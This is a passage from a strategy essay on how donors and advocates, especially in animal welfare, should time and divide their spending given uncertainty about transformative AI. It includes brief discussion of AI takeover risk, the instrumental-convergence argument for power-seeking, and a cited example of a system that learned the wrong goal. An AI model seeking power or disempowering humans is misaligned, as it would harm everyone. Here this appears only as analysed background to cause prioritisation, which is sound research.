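This second reason depends on influence because it requires wealth held before the transition to shape what comes after. The first doesn't, but it works only if donors still own their money after the transition, animals still need help, and donations make a difference. A donor who expects all present efforts to lose their effect at the transition needs some reason to think that saving money will still have one.

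Michael St Jules pointed out that advocates who invested in AI might later pay farms to treat hens better, but this counts as investing to give only if present donors have some say over that money. Otherwise, someone else has solved the problem, and donors have less reason to save for it.

Dickens's forecast for 2050 shows how demanding these conditions are. Dickens gave a 65% chance that no physical humans would be left, and money saved for farmed animals would presumably be useless in those futures. In the remaining 35%, the money would have to do nearly three times as much good as a donation today to break even. Investment returns might make up the difference, particularly if AI companies do well, but animals would also have to need help about as much as they do now in most of those futures.

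Donors with larger fortunes face the same choice. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that they should invest now and do most of their giving during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, he estimated in a draft that a large donor might give 5% of their current charitable budget before the end of 2029. The essay argues for 30 to 50%. It accepts that investments in AI could have very high returns, but predicts that the total money available for charity will grow even faster, because most future donors who take AI seriously have already invested in it, so a dollar given early would compete with fewer other donations.

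The disagreement is partly about what counts as saving. MacAskill distinguishes giving as usual, investing to give more later, and spending now on things that will help donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He thinks the last is often best. Manifund's essay replies that ordinary giving already provides much of this help. New organisations need years to work out what to do and earn people's trust. Donors learn which grants work only by making some, so a donor who has given away almost nothing by 2029 may not know how to give away a fortune in 2030.

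One commenter on the essay went further and argued that money given later will have far less effect whatever happens, because by then everyone will be dead, humanity will have lost already, or things will be going well, with plenty of funding and the best opportunities gone. This applies ScienceMon's reasoning to AI safety, but it leaves out the case that matters most to MacAskill, in which the transition lasts long enough for money to affect it.

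A modest reserve seems sensible for a charity whose cause would still exist during a gradual transition. The case for saving nearly everything is much weaker, since it requires a transition that is slow enough for people to act, profitable enough to reward investors, and leaves a world where donations can still help. The right amount to save also changes over time. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* recommends recalculating it before each donation, because even the fact that AI hasn't yet transformed the world is evidence about when it will.

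### When business as usual survives

Harris allows two exceptions to the rule that plans should change. Someone who has considered the evidence and still thinks transformative AI is unlikely in the next few years may reasonably keep their current plans. An organisation that is unusually good at slow work may also do so, as part of a movement in which others prepare for early AI. The formula implies two more exceptions.

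A group can keep its existing plan if that plan is the best option in every likely world. Rethink Priorities thinks funders who consider cultivated meat promising should try to prevent further bans whether or not AI makes a difference to the industry, so a group already doing this may have no reason to stop. But being the best option in every world is harder than being useful in every world. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* says that most of the projects it recommends, such as building relationships with AI companies, will be highly useful whenever AGI arrives. That makes them safe choices, but other projects might do more good in every case.

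A plan also needn't change if AI changes the value of every option in the same proportion. If AI halved the value of both research and removing barriers, research would still do two and a half times as much good. Dickens's claim that AI would make everything more cost-effective partly supports this view. But the changes are unlikely to be exactly proportional, and the evidence on cultivated meat suggests that AI helps much more with biology than with politics.

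Whether transformative AI is "unlikely soon" depends on how long the work takes. The 5.6% yearly chance that fits Ord's median date implies about a 21% chance within four years and a 58% chance within 15. With a switching point of 35%, a four-year project could continue as planned, while a 15-year one should change. Sandcastles similarly argues that advocates who expect AGI in five years should seriously consider abandoning everything they are doing, while those who expect it in 30 might mostly keep their current strategies and add a few new ones.

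Special skill can change the switching point a lot. If a research group is three times as good at research as the charity in the example, its work is worth 30 without transformative AI and 3 with it. It should keep doing research unless the chance of transformative AI is above 74%. Losses from switching also matter. If the original charity lost 2 units' worth of time and staff by moving to work on barriers, its switching point would rise from 35% to 47%.

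Harris guesses that few advocates who expect early AI can use this exception, because so few people understand the arguments and are willing to act on them that anyone who does already has an advantage at preparing for AI. This reasoning may have held for a campaigner choosing a new job in 2025, but it is less convincing for a laboratory with specialist equipment, whose staff could understand the arguments and still be poor lobbyists.

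### Changed forecasts and changed rankings

A group can take AI seriously and still keep its plan. If the chance of transformative AI rises from 10% to 30%, the value of research in the example falls from 9.1 to 7.3 and the value of removing barriers rises from 4.8 to 6.4. The charity should expect to achieve less, but research is still the better choice. If the chance then rises to 40%, research is worth 6.4 and removing barriers is worth 7.2, so the charity should switch, even though this second rise is only half as large as the first.

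A charity therefore needs a rough idea of its own switching point more than it needs the latest forecast of when AGI will arrive. If it would change its plan only above 70%, most news about AI shouldn't affect what it does this year. If the switching point is close to its current estimate, a report like METR's on Anthropic could change its mind. But the payoffs are so uncertain that it may do better to divide its effort than to reverse course with each new forecast.

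A British dispute over farm permits shows how a forecast can change all the arguments without settling which option is better. The campaign group Animal Rising tries to stop new factory farms by objecting to them before local councils. In the ordinary version of the dispute, according to Sandcastles, supporters say that this keeps animals out of factory farms and builds a movement that could later ban cruel imports. Opponents say that Britain will import more meat from countries with worse laws, and that British farms need new buildings to give animals the extra space they have promised.

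If an early transition is expected, supporters can argue that the campaign would show AI systems that human values were turning against factory farming. Opponents can answer that Britain should lead in automated farming, so that its relatively strict rules shape how the new farms treat animals. Sandcastles describes this as a better debate but leaves just as much uncertainty about who is right.

Farms abroad would take time to replace the blocked British ones, so if the transition came in 2029, the campaign might reduce the number of farmed animals for most of the time left before it. Its opponents' warning about imports would matter much more if the transition came in 2045, after those foreign farms had been running for years.

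## Dividing effort when it is uncertain whether AI can be influenced

Most people who work on a cause don't know whether they can influence AI. A donor who sees a 10% chance of influencing it has to decide how much to spend on trying and how much on work whose benefits arrive before the transition.

### Two uses for a budget

Let q now stand for the probability that people can influence AI, rather than the chance that a project outlasts the transition. Suppose spending a whole budget on AI does A units of good if influence is possible and none if it isn't, so its expected value is qA. Spending the budget on near-term work does B units of good in either case.

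If returns are constant, so that the last dollar does as much good as the first, the whole budget should go to AI when qA is greater than B, and to near-term work when it is smaller. If A is five times B, AI is the better choice only when q is above 20%. Uncertainty alone is not a reason to split the money. In this example, a donor who thinks q is 10%, and therefore gives 10% of the budget to AI, can expect 0.95B, less than the B expected from near-term work alone.

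Returns usually diminish, though, because donors fund the best projects first. Suppose the good done grows with the square root of spending, so that four times as much money does twice as much good. A donor who gives a share x of the budget to AI can then expect a total of

qA√x + B√(1 − x)

This is largest when an extra dollar would do equally much good in either place, which happens when

x ÷ (1 − x) = (qA ÷ B)²

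With A five times B, the shares are:

| q | Share for AI with constant returns | Share for AI with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | Any share does equally well | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 69% |
| 50% | 100% | 86% |

The square root is only a convenient assumption. If returns diminish faster, so that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, AI should get 33% at q = 10%. If they diminish more slowly, with good growing as spending to the power of three-quarters, AI should get 6%.

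The exact split matters less than you might expect from these differences. With square-root returns and q at 10%, the best split yields 1.12B, an even split yields 1.06B, and spending nothing on AI yields B. Any share for AI between 10% and 35% comes within 2% of the best result. Putting everything into AI is much worse, yielding only 0.5B.

### Where the model fails

In the model, work on AI at worst does nothing, but in reality it could also do harm. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of changing what AI does to a cause, with a 12% chance of improving the effect and an 8% chance of worsening it by the same amount. These partly cancel, so the donor should use a q of 4%, and the best share for AI falls from 50% to 4%. If the donor has no idea how the 20% divides between benefit and harm, the best share could be anything from zero to 50%, and the model can't be used to choose one. A donor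 who is clueless in this way could use bracketing to set aside the effects on AI, which would leave only the near-term work.

The value of q also varies by project. A campaign group has a much better chance of affecting a bill on cultivated meat than of affecting when transformative AI arrives, but the bill matters less. A donor should therefore estimate q and A together for each project, because multiplying the chance of winning an easy campaign by the importance of a hard one would make both look better than they are.

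The formula also gives questionable answers when A is very large. If a donor thinks influencing AI would do a million times as much good as near-term work, it assigns 99% of the money to AI even when q is one in 100,000. Anyone who distrusts tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs will distrust this answer too. The formula also always gives AI some money, however small q is, because it assumes the first few dollars are extremely productive. In practice, 6% of a small charity's budget might not pay for one member of staff.

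### The value of finding out

A donor might do better to learn more about q before dividing the money. Assume constant returns again, with A five times B and q at 10%. Without more information, the best choice is near-term work, which yields B. Suppose a perfect study could establish whether influence is possible. There is a 10% chance that it is, in which case the donor moves everything to AI and gets 5B. Otherwise the donor stays with near-term work and gets B. The expected result is 0.1 × 5B + 0.9 × B, or 1.4B, so the study would be worth funding even if it took just over a quarter of the budget.

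Information is most valuable to a donor who is close to switching. A perfect study raises the expected result from B to 1.8B when q = 20%, but only to 1.04B when q = 1%.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, which quickly lowers their value. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a positive result raises q from 10% to 31%, which is enough to justify moving the money. The expected result with the study is then 1.14B. A study that is right less than about 69% of the time is worth nothing to this donor, because even a positive result would leave q below 20%.

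Some useful research looks feasible. Lizka and West ask whether changes to the values of today's models would carry over to later ones. Researchers could begin to answer this by putting the same questions about animals to each new model a developer releases, and checking whether the answers change after the developer revises its written principles. Campaigners could also record every request they make to a developer or legislature before they know the outcome. After a few years, they could calculate a success rate that includes the failures they might otherwise forget. Lizka and West found no concrete chance to prevent a harmful lock-in, but they did not look for long, so a more thorough search would be informative even if it found nothing.

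All of this concerns influence that people can observe before the transition. No study can test whether a lasting change will be good for animals in a transformed world, which is where the model is weakest. A three-year study would also be no help if the transition came in two years.

### Playing to your outs

Some people respond to long odds by planning only for the worlds in which they can still make a difference. Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes its name for this strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that would still make a win possible. A player who is losing badly does better to work out which cards those are and play on the assumption that one of them will come, because trying to limit the damage almost always ends in defeat anyway.

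Ladish was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thought AI would very probably destroy humanity and suggested that people aim to "die with dignity", meaning to improve the odds of survival however slightly. Ladish accepted the strategy for the sake of argument but found the slogan demoralising. He also warned against relying on one clever scheme, and advised anyone without outs to spend their time looking for some, such as new technical approaches or policies that would slow the race between developers.

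Planning as if AI can be influenced makes sense when all the options do equally well in the worlds where it can't. Similarly, in a card game where a narrow defeat is as bad as a heavy one, only the draws that let a player win should affect how they play. If two AI projects would both achieve nothing if influence were impossible, multiplying the value of each by q, the probability that influence is possible, doesn't change which is better.

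The probability q that AI can be influenced matters when one of the options is a shrimp stunner, which helps shrimp whether or not anyone can influence AI. A donor who assumes that influence is possible will compare 5B for AI work with B for the stunner and choose AI. But if q is 10%, the expected value of the AI work is only 0.5B, half that of the stunner.

Ladish discusses a related danger, that people will plan around "comfortable improbabilities", meaning unlikely assumptions that make the problem easier to think about. A plan that needs three independent assumptions to hold, each with a 30% chance, has less than a 3% chance of working. Ladish still thinks it reasonable to work on one thing that has to succeed for humanity to survive, even if the other necessary things are unlikely to happen. That seems right if the step really is necessary. It is much less convincing when the plan only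 assumes that the situation is less serious than it looks, because such a plan may ignore the more likely situations without doing anything to avoid them.

The forum post *Which questions can't we punt* discusses which strategic questions people must answer now rather than leave to future AI, and it suggests how to use such assumptions properly. If some work matters only in worlds where AI does not help with these questions in time, the post recommends thinking explicitly about those worlds rather than just taking a percentage off the work's value. An advocate can first ask what would work best in an unlikely world, so that the plan fits a particular world, and then avoid the donor's mistake by multiplying the plan's value by that world's probability when comparing it with other projects.

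### Worlds that AI changes less

In *The future will be weirder than that*, Michael Dickens tries to persuade animal advocates that only two futures are plausible. In one, AI progress slows because it hits a natural limit or because people decide to stop. In the other, superintelligence makes the world radically strange. Dickens doesn't find it plausible that factory farming would continue after transformative AI arrives.

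One commenter agreed that advocates probably underestimate how strange things could get, but doubted that this should change much of their spending. If AI companies replace governments and an AI decides whether to allow cultivated meat, advocates may have no way to affect the decision. An AI trained to care about animals might realise that a pressure group had altered its values and discard them. A superintelligence might also work out for itself that factory farming is cruel and inefficient, in which case advocacy would have made no difference. On this view, most of the counterfactual impact of animal advocacy comes in futures where AI changes the world less or takes longer to do so.

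Dickens conceded that there is value in planning for a world without AGI, and some merit in the idea that AI is so unpredictable that advocates should favour traditional work that looks good in the near term. The post mainly criticised an inconsistent position, in which AI revolutionises the science of cultivated meat but leaves today's lobbies and legislatures in place. Dickens argued that someone who expects slow change should do traditional advocacy and someone who wants to affect AGI should work on AGI, and that preparing for regulatory battles after AGI does neither.

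This is too strict if the transition is gradual. Cheap cultivated meat might arrive some years before legislatures lose their power, and a sales ban would matter in those years. Even so, advocates who work on such bans should say how long they expect that period to last.

Dickens rejected the commenter's other points. If somebody altered an AI's training so that it wanted only to make paperclips, the AI might well know that its designers had wanted something else, but it would have no reason to restore their goals, since that would lead to fewer paperclips. The same would hold for an AI with altered views about animals. This reply seems sound for an AI that already has firm goals, but it doesn't show that a pressure group could instil them. In the experiments by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, ordinary further training removed a model's extra compassion for animals.

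Dickens thought that if a superintelligence would work out unaided that factory farming is wrong, advocates would have a reason to help make sure that superintelligence is aligned with human intentions. Dickens's preferred method is to campaign for a pause in AI development, which Dickens tentatively thinks is the best thing animal advocates can do. Even if aligned superintelligence already had a 90% chance of caring about animals, raising that to 91% might be worthwhile. In the model, a pause campaign combines a very large A with a small q, since a pause is among the things that a single small organisation is least able to bring about.

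The commenter's position and the argument for quick results both favour ordinary advocacy over work on AI, but they recommend different kinds. Suppose a quick project would help 100 animals by 2028, and a slow one would help 1,000 animals in 2040 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then. Someone who plans only for futures that AI changes slowly would choose the slow project, since those futures leave plenty of time for it, while someone who wants results before an early transition would choose the quick one.

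Work that produces results quickly also does good in futures that AI later transforms radically. A stunner installed in 2028 would reduce shrimp suffering for four years even if superintelligence arrived in 2032. The commenter's claim that impact lies mostly in less transformed worlds is therefore more plausible for slow work than for advocacy in general. Lizka and West similarly note that aiming at the normal era may amount to betting on a late transition, or on AI never being all that transformative.

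The reason AI would change less also matters to people who make that bet, because a government ban on advanced AI, an economic crash and a technical limit would each leave advocates with different allies and different amounts of money. Lizka and West suggest that the best worlds to target might be those in between, where AI is as important as the internet but not much more so. Advocates would then have new technology and perhaps far more funding, in a world they could still predict. But Lizka and West note that such worlds may be unlikely, or stranger than they sound.

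### Aiming at an early or a late transition

People who work on AI also have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines leverage as the expected effect of a strategy if a given scenario occurs.

The effect of work to prevent AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Two people estimated how good that future would be by multiplying several probabilities, including those of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, and ending up with people in power whose values are good enough. Both estimates were highest for AI arriving in 2035. They were 29% and 54% higher than for 2027, and 93% and 58% higher than for 2045, though the 93% appears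 to contain an error, since its inputs give about 75%. An early arrival might make it easier for a small group to seize power while progress is rapid, and authoritarian governments are likely to have more control over AI that arrives late.

On these numbers, a person should prepare for 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce takeover risk by roughly a third to a half more in the early scenario than in the later one. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably can. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organisations have time to grow. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover should tentatively prepare for 2045, since humanity is then more likely to have avoided takeover and to benefit from their work.

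The estimates are fragile. The two people who made them said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the ranking. A funder also has to multiply leverage by the probability of each scenario, which the note deliberately leaves out. The note appeared in January 2026, before METR's report on Anthropic. If a funder now thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, money aimed at 2035 is the better choice only if it would be more than twice as effective in its scenario as money aimed at 2027 would be in its own.

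Several of the underlying considerations apply to any cause. An early transition leaves less time for others to get involved, so each person's work makes up more of the total. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued, the community would be between 2.4 and 7.5 times as large by the end of 2035. Planning for 2028 is also easier, because the same companies and many of the same politicians will probably still be in charge.

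Deadlines are also a reason to prepare for early dates first. Suppose the transition will come in either 2031 or 2036, with equal probability. A team that spends the next five years preparing for 2031 can spend the following five preparing for 2036 if the transition hasn't come by then. So a team that wants to prepare equally for both dates should work only on the earlier one now. This plan fails if preparing for 2036 takes ten years, as building a research field or training future officials might.

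In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues for such slow work. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. Some slow projects also grow, as Giving What We Can did. Ord and William MacAskill launched it in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains their best option about half the time after they take AI into account. He thinks people who already specialise in AI risk are hedging strongly against an early transition and may be neglecting work that takes five years or more.

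The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving within five years should expect a new book to keep only half its value. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that governments should prepare for an early transition while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years. A government has enough staff to do both, but a person choosing a career usually has to pick one.

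### Keeping a small field alive

Some slow work, such as the study of wild animals' welfare, is hard to restart once it stops. The field's few researchers need many years to establish it as a science before governments are likely to act on most of its findings. Lizka and West tentatively suggest that most animal work aimed at the period after the transition should focus on wild animals rather than farmed ones, because people might keep nature for sentimental reasons long after farming has ended. If the field loses all its funding now, the opportunity to do that work may disappear.

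A funder can value the option to continue a programme separately from the full programme. Suppose the full programme costs as much as near-term work that would do 30 units of good. The programme would do 100 units of good if AI changes the world slowly, which has a 10% chance, and none otherwise. Committing to it now means giving up 30 units for an expected 10. But the funder could spend the equivalent of 4 units to keep a few researchers employed for five years, and spend the remaining 26 only if change turned out to be slow. The expected cost would then be 4 + 0.1 × 26 = 6.6 units, for the same expected benefit of 10.

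So a field can be worth keeping open even when it isn't worth funding in full. The gain of 3.4 units is the entire option value, so a funder who added a bonus for it would count it twice. The calculation assumes that five years is long enough to learn how fast AI is changing the world, and that a closed field couldn't reopen later at a reasonable cost.

AI might make it cheaper to restart research that has stopped. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an essay about AI safety, argues that even a very incomplete research agenda could be useful if transformative AI arrives early, because people could ask AI systems to continue it. Without such agendas, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The same could be true of wild animal welfare, where a good list of unanswered questions about how fish and insects live might still be useful after the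 people who wrote it have left the field. That is a reason to spend some of the money on publishing data and open questions, and it slightly weakens the case for paying salaries just to keep a team together.

### Diversification by large funders

The shares from the square-root model apply to everyone's combined spending, which a small donor hardly changes. Suppose q is 10%, so that AI should get 20% of the total, and AI currently gets 5%. The next dollar would then do about 2.2 times as much good in AI as in near-term work, so a small donor should give only to AI. If AI already gets 40%, the small donor should give only to near-term work. In both cases, splitting the donation 20/80 between AI and near-term work would do less good.

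A large funder is in a different position because its grants use up the best opportunities. After it has funded the strongest few AI projects, the next one may be worse than a stunner, so it should divide its money even if it cares only about the expected total. It can also afford to sustain several small fields and to pay for research into q, which would help every other donor.

Many funders interested in AI have another reason to diversify, since their wealth comes from shares in AI companies. Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich if AI arrives by 2027, but unable to spend most of its money effectively in time. If AI arrives later, these funders would have more time but might have less money, because today's leading companies might have lost their lead or their value. Selling some shares now to pay for slow work would let them contribute more in scenarios where that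 work matters, though they would give up some profit if the shares kept rising.

### Doubts about the size of the risk

Some people give little to AI work because they doubt that AI is dangerous, not because they doubt that anyone can influence it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines a leading argument for the danger, which is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it and could permanently disempower humanity.

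Thorstad replies that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument therefore works only if AI systems are so indifferent to people that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment. Existing examples of AI learning the wrong goal fall far short of this. One simple system, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. When Thorstad told GPT-4o that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it still refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

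A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable system would do over months of independent work. Refuting the leading arguments for a risk also does not show that the risk is small, and Thorstad claims only that the arguments fail to establish the risk. He adds that such doubts may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes.

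In the model, this kind of doubt lowers A, while doubt about influence lowers q. Halving either has the same effect on how to divide a budget, but the consequences for research differ. A donor with A at 5B and q at 10% would gain 0.4B from learning whether influence is possible. With A at 2.5B and q at 20%, the donor would gain only 0.3B, and might learn more from studying how AI systems acquire their goals.

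They also affect which other work looks best. If AI is likely to be catastrophic and nobody can prevent it, the later benefits of saving a child or passing a law may never arrive, so relieving pain this year looks better by comparison. Doubt about the danger weakens this reason for favouring work with immediate benefits.

An animal advocate could accept everything Thorstad says and still think A is large. Even an AI that never sought power could help farmers raise more chickens at lower cost if its owners asked it to.

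## What follows for particular causes

The arguments about AI have different implications for different causes. An AI that makes chicken cheaper to produce would be bad for chickens, but it might also design cheaper drugs for malaria patients. The implications for each cause depend on four questions: how soon the work pays off, whether its effects could outlast the transition, whether AI might solve or worsen the problem whatever people in the cause do, and whether those people can influence AI, or at least what AI does to their cause. The answers in this table are rough judgements.

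| Cause | How soon the work pays off | Could its effects outlast the transition? | What AI might do anyway | Influence over AI or its effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed animals | From under 2 years for stunners to 14 or more for laws | Unlikely for company pledges, possible for laws | Replace farming, or make farms more productive | Some, over bans on substitutes and rules for farms |
| Wild animals | About 20 years for a mature science | Possibly, if nature survives | Make large-scale help possible, or spread wildlife to other planets | Very little so far |
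| Global health and development | Days or weeks for nets and vaccines, decades for schooling and growth | Yes for lives saved, doubtful for higher earnings | Cure diseases and end poverty, or take away poor countries' export jobs | Some, over who gets new treatments |
| Climate change | A few years for adaptation, decades for most emission cuts | Yes, if people still depend on the climate | Make clean energy cheap, or use far more energy | Little |
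| Pandemics and nuclear war | A few years for warning systems, a decade or more for disarmament | Yes, if they prevent a collapse | Make attacks easier, or defences better | Some, through rules on AI in weapons and biology |
| AI safety | Months to many years | Yes, if it affects a lock-in | Do much of the safety research itself | The most direct, but small for one organisation |

AI can make some work on a problem more valuable and the rest less valuable. If AI will cure a disease in ten years, today's research into a cure loses most of its value, but keeping patients alive for those ten years becomes more worthwhile.

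### Farmed animals

Farmed animal work is fairly easy to rank by how soon it helps animals, with shrimp stunners first, corporate pledges next and laws last. If the work has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year, a new pledge is almost three times as likely as the leaked EU cage ban to still matter when it takes effect. A new law like the ban therefore has to do about three times as much good as a pledge to be equally worthwhile. That multiple is lower for a law that advocates are close to winning.

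AI could also change what each kind of work achieves before the transition. *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* discusses precision livestock farming, in which cameras and sensors monitor animals and software helps manage them. Companies might argue that this monitoring makes cage-free barns unnecessary. Advocates could then demand measured improvements in welfare and use AI to check farm footage for broken promises. But healthier animals may make farms more profitable, which would undermine campaigns meant to end farming by making it gradually more expensive. This is less of a problem for advocates who only want to help hens in the next few years.

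*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* warns that AI farm software could raise both production and suffering on millions of farms before advocates can respond. If a few suppliers end up providing most of this software, persuading one of them to build in welfare standards would affect many farms, as in other supply-chain work. Advocates would need to reach these suppliers before farms bought the equipment.

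Another option is to persuade canteens and caterers to serve less meat. Doing this now would give advocates experience they could use once substitutes match meat on taste and price. But it could backfire, because an institution that mainly wants to cut its emissions might replace beef with fish, which would harm many more animals.

One commenter on the same post gave a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on farming becoming obsolete. If animal welfare donors will be far richer in some years, they will be able to buy most of the same improvements easily then, so today's work will make little difference after that point. The commenter would therefore look for large benefits within about ten years.

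### Wild animals

Much less can be done quickly for wild animal welfare. Researchers can't yet measure the welfare of most wild species, and they know of only a few ways to help, such as fertility control and more humane pest management. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity, is trying to build an academic field around these questions. In 2025 its strategy director, Mal Graham, examined whether transformative AI would make that plan pointless. Graham defined transformative AI by its ability to outdo the most highly trained human minds rather than by its effects on the economy.

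Graham's advice depends on whether transformative AI will arrive within 20 years, a guess at how long the field needs before decision-makers regularly take its findings seriously. If AI will take longer than that, Graham advises choosing research mainly for how much it helps the field grow. If AI will come sooner and the world afterwards could take many forms, Graham advises splitting research between helping animals before AI arrives, growing the field and preparing to use AI. Someone who expects AI within 20 years and is confident that an academic field will be irrelevant afterwards should mostly drop field-building.

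Graham found the mixed approach most reasonable, and saw only a 5% chance that AI would speed up progress so much that building an academic field of wild animal welfare would be a mistake. Building the field would add researchers, and 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each might still achieve much more than 50 scientists with ten each. It would also give the cause more legitimacy. Few officials have heard of wild animal welfare, and Graham expects that to remain an obstacle in most futures after AI arrives.

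The 5% looks too low. Graham partly justifies it by saying a robust field isn't far off, which is hard to reconcile with needing 20 years. The experts Graham cited gave transformative AI a 10 to 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while a constant yearly rate that fits Toby Ord's median gives 68%. Graham also told a reader that the case for academic legitimacy was "suspiciously convenient" coming from an academic.

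Graham's advice about which research to do depends less on these numbers. AI will probably speed up modelling and data analysis long before robots can catch a wild animal and draw its blood, so Graham suggests leaving some modelling to future AI and doing more physiological experiments now. Data on how wild animals live would also be useful, because even an AI that cared about them would give bad advice without such data. But waiting has a drawback, because Graham would very likely put modelling first if transformative AI were certain never to arrive. Some questions also need to be answered before all the others, since researchers can do little until somebody has validated a measure of welfare for at least a few species.

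An early transition would also bring forward some arguments that the field has so far avoided. Conservationists and animal rights advocates mostly want people to leave wild animals alone. That view causes little trouble while nobody can do much for those animals, but it would matter a great deal if AI made large interventions possible within a few years. Graham would spend more on public communication if AI is close.

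The field's importance after the transition depends partly on how many animals will then be wild. Most animals are wild today, and cheap substitutes could end animal farming without reducing the number of wild animals. Settling other planets might add more. In *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, several people expected settlers to spread ecosystems rather than farms, because ecosystems could help regulate a planet's atmosphere and farms are an inefficient way to make food. Aidan Kankyoku thought people were more likely to take factory farms with them than nature. Graham's colleague Luke Hecht would worry more about Mars, where settlers would probably live on the ground, than about Venus, where they might live in stations high in the atmosphere and have less reason to bring live animals.

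Whether to work on wild animals depends on more than how many there are. Jim Buhler, another participant, replied that one also has to compare how well or badly wild and farmed animals live. Under the near-term argument, the less anyone can do for wild animals before the transition, the weaker the case for working on them.

### The March 2026 debate

The thread was part of an EA Forum debate, held from 23 to 29 March 2026, on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". An earlier wording said "probably", meaning a 70% chance. People voted by placing themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Steven Rouk, commenting on the final result, saw "a bit of a majority" disagreeing, with one cluster around "mostly disagree", another around "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree".

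This vote is hard to turn into a probability because voters chose their own definitions of AGI and of things going well, and didn't all use the scale the same way. Michael Dickens gave AGI about a 70% chance of going well for animals, which was exactly the threshold for "probably", and joked that this might mean voting in the middle.

The most common argument for disagreeing, made by many voters, was that industrialisation made people richer but also led to factory farming, so there was no reason to expect the next major technology to be better for animals. Erich Grunewald thought this pattern could reverse because meat may have little room left to become cheaper, tastier or more convenient, while substitutes have a lot. People should then eventually have to give up less to act on their concern for animals.

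Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, estimated that if AGI goes well for humans, there is about a 30% chance it also goes well for animals. He began with 50%, to represent complete ignorance, and lowered it mainly because he expects a successful AGI to follow roughly the values of today's average person, who tolerates factory farming and ignores most suffering in the wild. If AGI locked those values in, moral progress would stop. He sees two main ways for AGI to go well for animals: people's values might remain free to improve, or animals might benefit by accident, for example because cultivated meat became cheaper.

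Some of his pessimism comes from his definitions. He counts AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as now, so a mediocre future counts. He counts it as going well for animals only if the balance of good and bad experiences improves meaningfully and good experiences outweigh bad ones. Kevin Xia suggested in the thread that the better AI goes for humans, the more likely factory farming is to disappear as a side effect. If so, a stricter definition of success for humans might raise his estimate, at least for farmed animals.

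Buhler voted 0% but was not predicting that things would go badly for animals. He thinks that important considerations point both ways, that people have surely missed some, and that judgements about how to weigh the rest are unlikely to beat chance. He therefore thinks nobody should choose between causes by assuming that a good future for humans will be good for animals, or that it will be bad for them.

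### What the debate means for moving to AI safety

Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings of the statement. The first is that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. The second is only that animals tend to do well in futures where humans do, perhaps because people in those futures are rich and have little use for factory farms. An animal advocate considering a move to AI safety needs the first reading to be true, because the second doesn't imply that the move would help animals.

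The advocate also needs to know what would happen to animals if AI safety failed. Buhler pointed out that an AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably end animal farming too. If farming would have ended sooner without AI safety work, its later end isn't a benefit of that work.

Suppose that an AI takeover would leave no animals, and that this outcome has a value of zero. If AGI that goes well for humans has a 30% chance of being good for animals and is otherwise bad for them, preventing a takeover helps animals on balance only if the benefit to them in the good futures is more than 2.3 times the harm in the bad ones. If the chance is 70%, preventing a takeover helps unless the harm is more than 2.3 times the benefit. Eckerström Liedholm's 30% doesn't fit this calculation exactly, because the remaining 70% includes futures that are fairly good for animals but don't meet his standard.

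A small chance of a terrible outcome could also decide the choice between causes. One voter thought that a rogue AI had perhaps a 0.1% chance of spreading animals to other planets, and that an AGI friendly to humans was at least ten times as likely to do so. The voter thought this could outweigh everything else if most of those animals had bad lives, but held the view tentatively and did not treat it as a guide to action.

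Someone who accepts Eckerström Liedholm's estimate has a reason to work on how AI treats animals rather than on AI safety in general. He suggests working with developers and policymakers, and warns that demanding an AI with ideal values could make it harder to build one that is safe for people. An AI that simply added up welfare might accept the death of all humans if that helped vast numbers of tiny sea creatures.

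Kankyoku is more optimistic, estimating about 70%, but thinks the remaining risk is too large to leave to people working only on human interests. *Best of*, the organiser's selection from the week's 18 posts, summarises his view that animal advocacy and AI alignment belong to a wider movement to make AI go well. An advocate who agrees with him has some reason to support ordinary AI safety and a stronger reason to push for it to include animals.

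Buhler's position gives advocates no reason to switch causes for the sake of animals. They could still switch for the sake of people, or they could stay and choose work with clear benefits before the transition, which is what bracketing would recommend if they were clueless about everything after that.

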